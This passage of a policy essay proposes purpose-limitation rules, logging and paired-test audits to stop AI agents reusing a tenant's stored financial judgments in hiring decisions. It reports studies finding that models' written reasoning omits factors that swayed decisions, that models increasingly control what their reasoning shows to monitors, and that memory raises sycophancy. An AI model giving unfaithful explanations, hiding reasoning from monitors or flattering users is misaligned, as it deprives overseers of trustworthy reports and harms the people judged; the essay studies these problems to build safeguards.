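"Use" would include forming a judgment, reading it from memory, and relying on another agent's answer based on it. The law would also have to specify which purposes can be combined. Otherwise the property company could declare from the start that it logs repair calls for "housing and hiring". Smaller tasks, such as scheduling a plumber, could stay under a looser test like the GDPR's, since no legislature could list everything an agent does.

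### Translating the credit reporting scheme

The FCRA depends on a separation between the agency that holds the information and the lender or employer that wants it. An AI agent collects information, evaluates it and uses the result itself, so no separate party can refuse to release the information. The first step towards a similar rule for agents is to have something other than the agent control its memory.

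Goel and colleagues, who built the HEAMS tests, give three reasons for making the memory system responsible. Stored information outlives the agent that stored it. Several agents may share a memory, which is then only as safe as the least careful of them. And an agent with a task to finish will use any information that helps, so it is poorly suited to decide what it may see.

These reasons are sound, but they concern a memory that serves its user. The property company would own both the recruitment agent and the memory system that is supposed to refuse it. Separate software doesn't create a separate interest, so the rule also needs duties that outsiders can check:

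| Part of the FCRA | Rule for agents | What carries over | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of purposes | A law lists the important decisions, and a label on each stored item names those it may serve | A company can't add a purpose by describing its business more broadly | No list covers every small task |
| Certification before access | Software outside the agent certifies the purpose of each task | Someone states a purpose before seeing anything | The purpose can change in mid-task |
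| Agency's duty to refuse | The memory system checks the purpose at every read | The party that wants the information doesn't decide | There may be no report to withhold, because the agent can form the judgment during the task |
| List of recipients | A log records who started each task, why, and what the agent read | People can find out who used their information | The log can't show what affected the decision |
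| Age limits | Judgments expire after three months unless the company checks them again | Old information stops counting | The agent can repeat an expired judgment from older records |
| Adverse action notice | The company names the judgments the agent used | A refusal triggers the duty | The agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones |
| Disputes | The company corrects the source and every judgment drawn from it | People can challenge errors | "Unreliable" is an opinion and may contain no provable error |
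| Liability | The company that uses the agent pays fixed damages | People don't have to prove a loss | Outsiders rarely see the misuse |

The three-month limit comes from the FCRA's rule on what acquaintances tell an investigator.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* shows how software could carry out the check at each read. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) lets an agent read an item d only if four conditions all hold:

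class(d) ≤ C ∧ user ∈ ACL(d) ∧ scope(d) ∩ Θ ≠ ∅ ∧ purpose ∈ Purposes

In this scheme, an agent may use a memory only if the memory is no more sensitive than a set limit, the user is on its access list, it belongs to a business area the agent may work in, and the current purpose is on a list of allowed purposes. Each memory also has an owner and a time limit.

The last condition is too weak for the property company. It checks the task against the purposes allowed under a general profile, not those allowed for the item itself. If one profile covers both leasing and hiring, the judgment about Dana passes the check in a hiring task. The condition should be purpose ∈ P(d), where P(d) is the item's own label.

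Record-keeping will require new software. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that in a working financial deployment, no agent framework on its own produced a record of each decision that could support an adverse action notice. The logs were good enough for debugging but not for reconstructing the main reasons for a refusal.

Several proposals would let people see such records. Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, suggest "permission receipts" that explain which data an agent accessed for a task. Stanford HAI's workshop report recommends an append-only log, where software can add entries but nobody can remove them. For a company's agent, someone outside the company should hold a copy of the log, since Clarity tried to have the evidence of its own misuse deleted. The log should identify records by number and omit their contents,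 so that it doesn't become another memory for the agent to search.

Hahn and Alva argue that an organization that builds, buys or deploys an AI system remains responsible for how it uses personal data. That principle is right, but it doesn't help someone who can't prove how their data was used. Courts could presume that a company used a judgment about a person in a decision if it can't produce the log for that decision. This would sometimes penalize an honest company whose log had failed, but without the presumption, a company would do better in court with no log.

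### When the purpose changes in mid-task

A lender knows why it needs a credit report before ordering one, but an AI agent may work out what information it needs during a task. In an article for the IAPP, Navaie describes an assistant asked to schedule a follow-up appointment with a doctor. The assistant reads recent emails for context and notices a discharge note that mentions diabetes. It then labels the mailbox "endocrinology" to help it sort future messages, creating a health record that nobody asked for.

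Navaie proposes a purpose lock with a goal-change gate. The platform stores the agent's goal where other software can inspect it. If the agent tries to go beyond that goal, the platform checks whether the new purpose is lawful and compatible, then blocks the step, asks for consent or sends the question to a person.

Zhu and Wang instead divide the task in advance. Suppose a user asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete the one the user approves. The first certificate allows the agent only to read and summarize. The software issues a second certificate for deletion after the user picks a record. A single certificate for the whole request would let the agent delete records while it was still searching.

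Dividing tasks works best where the steps are predictable, as they usually are in hiring. The gate is more useful for open-ended work, but it relies on software detecting that the goal has changed. An agent that reads an applicant's address and then searches the rent accounts has clearly changed purpose. But no gate would detect the change if the agent only started reasoning about the applicant's finances while reading the application.

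### Closing the known gaps

The rule would fail if it copied the FCRA's first-party exclusion, because all the information the property company's agent has about Dana comes from the company's own dealings. Agents also create first-party information by interacting with people. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent suggests going for a run, and the person's refusal may reveal something about their physical condition. A rule for agents should therefore cover first-party judgments, while still letting a landlord consult its rent records when it renews a lease.

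The rule should also apply according to how information is used, whatever the company or its supplier intended when the agent stored it. For memory, Ding and colleagues state the principle that a record written in one context must not silently authorize use in another. Under this approach, a company could not exempt itself with a disclaimer like the "not for FCRA use" notices that have protected some data sellers.

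Consent is harder, because asking users about each reuse of a memory could mean asking constantly. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes "contextual containment", under which companies would keep separate memories for areas such as entertainment, finance and health, and would need explicit consent to each reuse across them. It predicts that this would work better with auditable logs and outside oversight. *What should AI forget?* (2026) argues that as memories accumulate, users can't keep reviewing them individually and should instead set lasting policies that the system applies everywhere.

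Lasting policies suit someone's own assistant, but they don't help Dana, because the property company's staff would set them. For decisions about other people, judgments from another area should be off limits by default. Consent should count only if the person gives it separately, for one named decision. Employers shouldn't be allowed to ask applicants for tenancy information at all.

### Why the agent's own explanation is not enough

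Neither the agent's explanation of why it ranked Dana ninth nor the reasoning it wrote before deciding is good evidence of what it used in the ranking, though these would be the easiest things to check.

US law already sets a suitable standard for reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that a lender using a credit scoring system must give reasons that "relate only to those factors actually scored", and must not leave out any principal reason. A lender with a simple scorecard can identify the reasons from the points each factor received, but a language model has no such list of points, and its explanation is more generated text.

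A language model's stated reasoning often omits factors that affected its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the sentence changed the model's decision, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In other cases, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern in one version of the application and as acceptable in the other.

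Written reasoning is also becoming less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some properties that monitoring relies on are weakening faster than the institute expected.

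OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that better initial training makes models more capable without written reasoning, and that later training can increase models' control over what they write. The paper calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

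A company can still catch violations by reading the agent's written reasoning, for example if the agent writes "late rent suggests unreliability". But an agent that writes only about experience and availability may have considered the late rent too.

### Comparing decisions with and without the judgment

The first test needs no statistics. The auditor puts the judgment in the memory system, starts a hiring task, and records everything the agent receives, then removes the judgment and repeats the task. If the software gives the agent the same text and tool results both times, the stored judgment can't affect the decision. If anything differs, the purpose check has failed.

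Large systems have many routes by which information can reach a model, so the auditor should also compare outcomes. Suppose the auditor prepares 1,336 invented applications, the number that Arcuschin and colleagues used for hiring. The agent considers each one twice. In one run the memory contains the judgment that the applicant is in financial trouble and unwell, and in the other it contains a neutral note about the tenancy. The outcomes might be:

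| | Interview with neutral note | No interview with neutral note |
|---|---|---|
| **Interview with judgment** | 427 | 53 |
| **No interview with judgment** | 107 | 749 |

The agent interviews 40.0% of applicants with the neutral note and 35.9% with the judgment, a difference of 4.0 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs where the decision changed:

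(107 − 53)² / (107 + 53) = 18.2

If the judgment had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 18.2 or higher about once in 50,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is 2.2 to 5.9 points.

Fifty-three applicants got an interview only with the damaging judgment. The judgment may not have helped them, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Random changes go both ways and tend to cancel out, so a real effect would show up as more decisions changing in one direction than the other.

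The number of pairs needed depends on the share of decisions that change, ψ, and the smallest effect worth detecting, δ. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold, it is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 · ψ / δ²

With ψ = 12%, as in the example, this gives:

| Smallest effect to detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 95 |
| 4 points | 590 |
| 2 points | 2,350 |
| 1 point | 9,400 |

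A company that tests 100 applications and finds no effect has therefore ruled out very little. To support a claim that the effect is below one point, the whole confidence interval should lie within one point of zero. That would take at least 4,600 pairs, even if the changes in each direction balanced exactly.

### What paired tests have found

Researchers have used paired tests like this on language models for several years, mostly to look for discrimination. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés and changed the names to suggest a different race or gender. In a simple setting, an instruction not to discriminate removed the difference in interview rates. But when they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview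 rates for the same résumés differed by up to 12% despite the instruction. The models favoured Black and female candidates, and their written reasoning showed no sign of this.

An auditor should therefore test the company's actual prompts, not simplified versions, and look for effects in both directions. The result also suggests that telling a recruitment agent to ignore tenancy records would be a weak safeguard.

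Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for hidden influences. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes traits that might matter. The software then adds or removes each trait, runs the decision both ways, and applies McNemar's test. It flags any trait that changes decisions significantly but is cited in the tested model's reasoning in no more than 30% of the changed cases. Across seven models, most of the hidden influences on hiring were 3 to 5 points. One model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages.

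To measure how much the method misses, the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 ways. The method detected 34 of them, so a clean audit is encouraging but doesn't rule out bias. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

Newer tests compare agents with memory on and off. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that agents told users what they wanted to hear in 19.3% of sycophancy tests without memory and in about 37.5% to 44.9% with it. Because the agents often fail even without memory, only the increase of 18 to 26 points is due to memory. *Memadapter* (2026) counts the answers that are right without a memory and wrong with it. Hiring rarely has one right answer, so an auditor of hiring agents has to count the decisions that memory changes in either direction.

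An auditor can easily remove the wrong source of personal information. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a user profile and retrieved memories in all four on-off combinations, with 800 cases for each type of risk. For irrelevant personalization, the profile lowered the quality score by 2.05 points and the retrieved memories by a negligible 0.01. An auditor who removed only the memories would have concluded that personal information hardly mattered. In the property company's case, the audit should remove the judgment from Dana's profile, the memory, any summaries and the activity logs.

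*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to choose test tasks. For each memory, it includes a task where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and a risky one where using it would be a mistake. For the judgment about Dana's finances, these could be, in order, a new payment plan, a plumber's visit and a job application. Including the first task would reveal a system that passes the other two only because it never uses memory.

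ConMem uses the comparison to decide which memories to keep. Its decisions matched users' own in 75.2% of cases, only slightly more than the 72.2% a system that kept everything would have matched. The comparison is therefore better suited to auditing a fixed rule than to replacing one.

A single audit also becomes outdated. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the impact assessments in the EU's AI Act for being one-off or periodic, while agents may regularly change their behaviour. The company should repeat the tests when it changes the model, the prompts or the memory software, and at intervals in between.

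### Testing for a judgment the agent forms again

Removing a memory can't reveal whether the agent inferred the same information again. If the agent concludes from Dana's application that money is tight, it can do so both with and without the memory, and the test will find no difference.

The auditor has to change the clue instead. In one version of each application, the applicant asks the recruiter whether the company offers wage advances, and in the other, which day it pays wages. The questions are about the same length, and neither bears on the applicant's ability. If the applications that ask about advances get fewer interviews, the agent is probably drawing a conclusion about the applicant's finances. Karvonen and Marks did something similar when they removed names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some models inferred race from the college and treated applicants differently.

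Some clues are harder to isolate. A gap in employment may suggest financial trouble, but it also means less experience, which an employer may consider. Arcuschin and colleagues had a model check whether each change to an application altered anything besides the intended trait, and the check removed 42% of the proposed traits.

If a test finds re-inference, Karvonen and Marks suggest a possible remedy. They located the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and neutralized them while the model was running. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5%. A developer might be able to do the same for "in financial trouble", but the study covered only race and gender, and the method requires access to the model's internals. For most companies, the practical remedy is to leave the clue out of what the agent reads.

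### Dana's application under the rule

In March, Dana asks to pay overdue rent in instalments. The agent records the plan and may also store the judgment that Dana could have trouble paying the rent. The memory system labels the judgment "rent account" and "lease renewal" and sets it to expire in June. The system does not store the judgment that Dana is unwell, because no listed purpose allows the landlord to use it.

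In May, Dana applies to renew the lease, and the agent may read the financial judgment. If it recommends a larger deposit, the company has to show Dana the judgment first, as the FCRA already requires employers to do with reports. Dana could answer that an employer had paid wages a month late. The company would then correct its record and delete the judgment based on it. If the company instead renews on the usual terms, it doesn't have to show Dana the judgment, which stays in memory.

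A few days before it expires, Dana applies for a job at the company. The recruiter starts the task from a form, which sets the purpose to "hiring". The resulting certificate covers only the applications for this job. When the agent searches for Dana's name, the memory system compares the labels and returns nothing. The reply must be identical to the one for a person with no record, because "access denied" would reveal that the company has a record on Dana.

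Partway through, the recruiter asks the agent whether any of the applicants have caused the company problems before. The software blocks the request because it is for a new purpose. The agent ranks the applicants on their qualifications, total experience and availability, so it doesn't see the gap in Dana's employment history or the question about wage advances. Dana comes third and gets an interview, but the job goes to someone with more experience. The rejection notice lists the information the agent used and includes instructions for requesting the log.

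Suppose that one control had failed. The agent found the judgment in an old activity log, and Dana came ninth. The agent's explanation still mentions only experience and availability, but the copy of the log held outside the company shows that the agent opened a tenancy record during the hiring task.

An auditor can then examine this decision by running Dana's application 100 times with the record and 100 times with a neutral one. If Dana reaches the top five in 71 of the neutral runs but only 12 of the others, the record greatly reduced Dana's chance of an interview. A dispute about one person can be tested this way with a single application, though an audit of the whole system needs many applicants. Dana would receive fixed damages without having to prove that the interview would have led to a job.

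### Cost, personalization and emergencies

Small companies will object to the cost. At an assumed 5 cents per run and two runs per pair, testing 590 pairs would cost $59 and testing 9,400 would cost $940. Writing realistic applications and interpreting the results would cost more, as would the labels, certificates and logs. Navaie argues that such controls save money overall by preventing incidents and making people's requests easier to answer, but gives no figures.

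Vendors that supply agents to many companies should do most of the work, since they can build and test the controls once. Their tests don't cover a customer's own prompts, so each customer would still have to run a short test of its own. A cheaper option for a small landlord is to use separate agents for leasing and hiring, with no shared memory, which would require far fewer controls.

The rule would make agents less helpful, because much of their value comes from connecting information, and the HEAMS tests of recall policies showed that this loss is real. But the rule applies only when an organization judges someone for an important decision. Dana's own assistant could still take the late wages into account when it plans a holiday. Relevance is the right standard for a personal assistant, and Pulipaka and colleagues use it too. When the company is judging Dana, the company benefits from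 the connection and any harm falls on Dana, so relevance alone isn't a good enough reason to make it.

Emergencies are the most serious objection, because ignoring known information can be dangerous. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which a person's history makes an otherwise safe answer unsafe for them. If a tenant's heating fails on a January night and an earlier message mentioned a newborn baby, the agent should send someone at once, whatever label the message has. But more memory is not always safer, because the survey also describes cases where true memories about a person lead a model to treat a harmful request as innocent.

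The rule could allow an exception for preventing imminent and serious harm to someone. Each use of the exception should be logged, cover only one task, and give no permission for later decisions. The company would also have to tell the person afterwards. An employer's general worry about theft would not qualify.

Some cases are difficult even though they are not emergencies. For example, a company might know only from its tenancy records that an applicant for a caretaker's job, which comes with keys to every flat, once threatened a neighbour with a knife. Few people would want the recruiter not to know. The best answer is for legislators to add a narrow purpose to the list, allowing companies to use records of violence when hiring for jobs with access to people's homes. It should cover recorded incidents, not an agent's inference that someone seems aggressive, and the applicant should be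 able to respond before the company decides.
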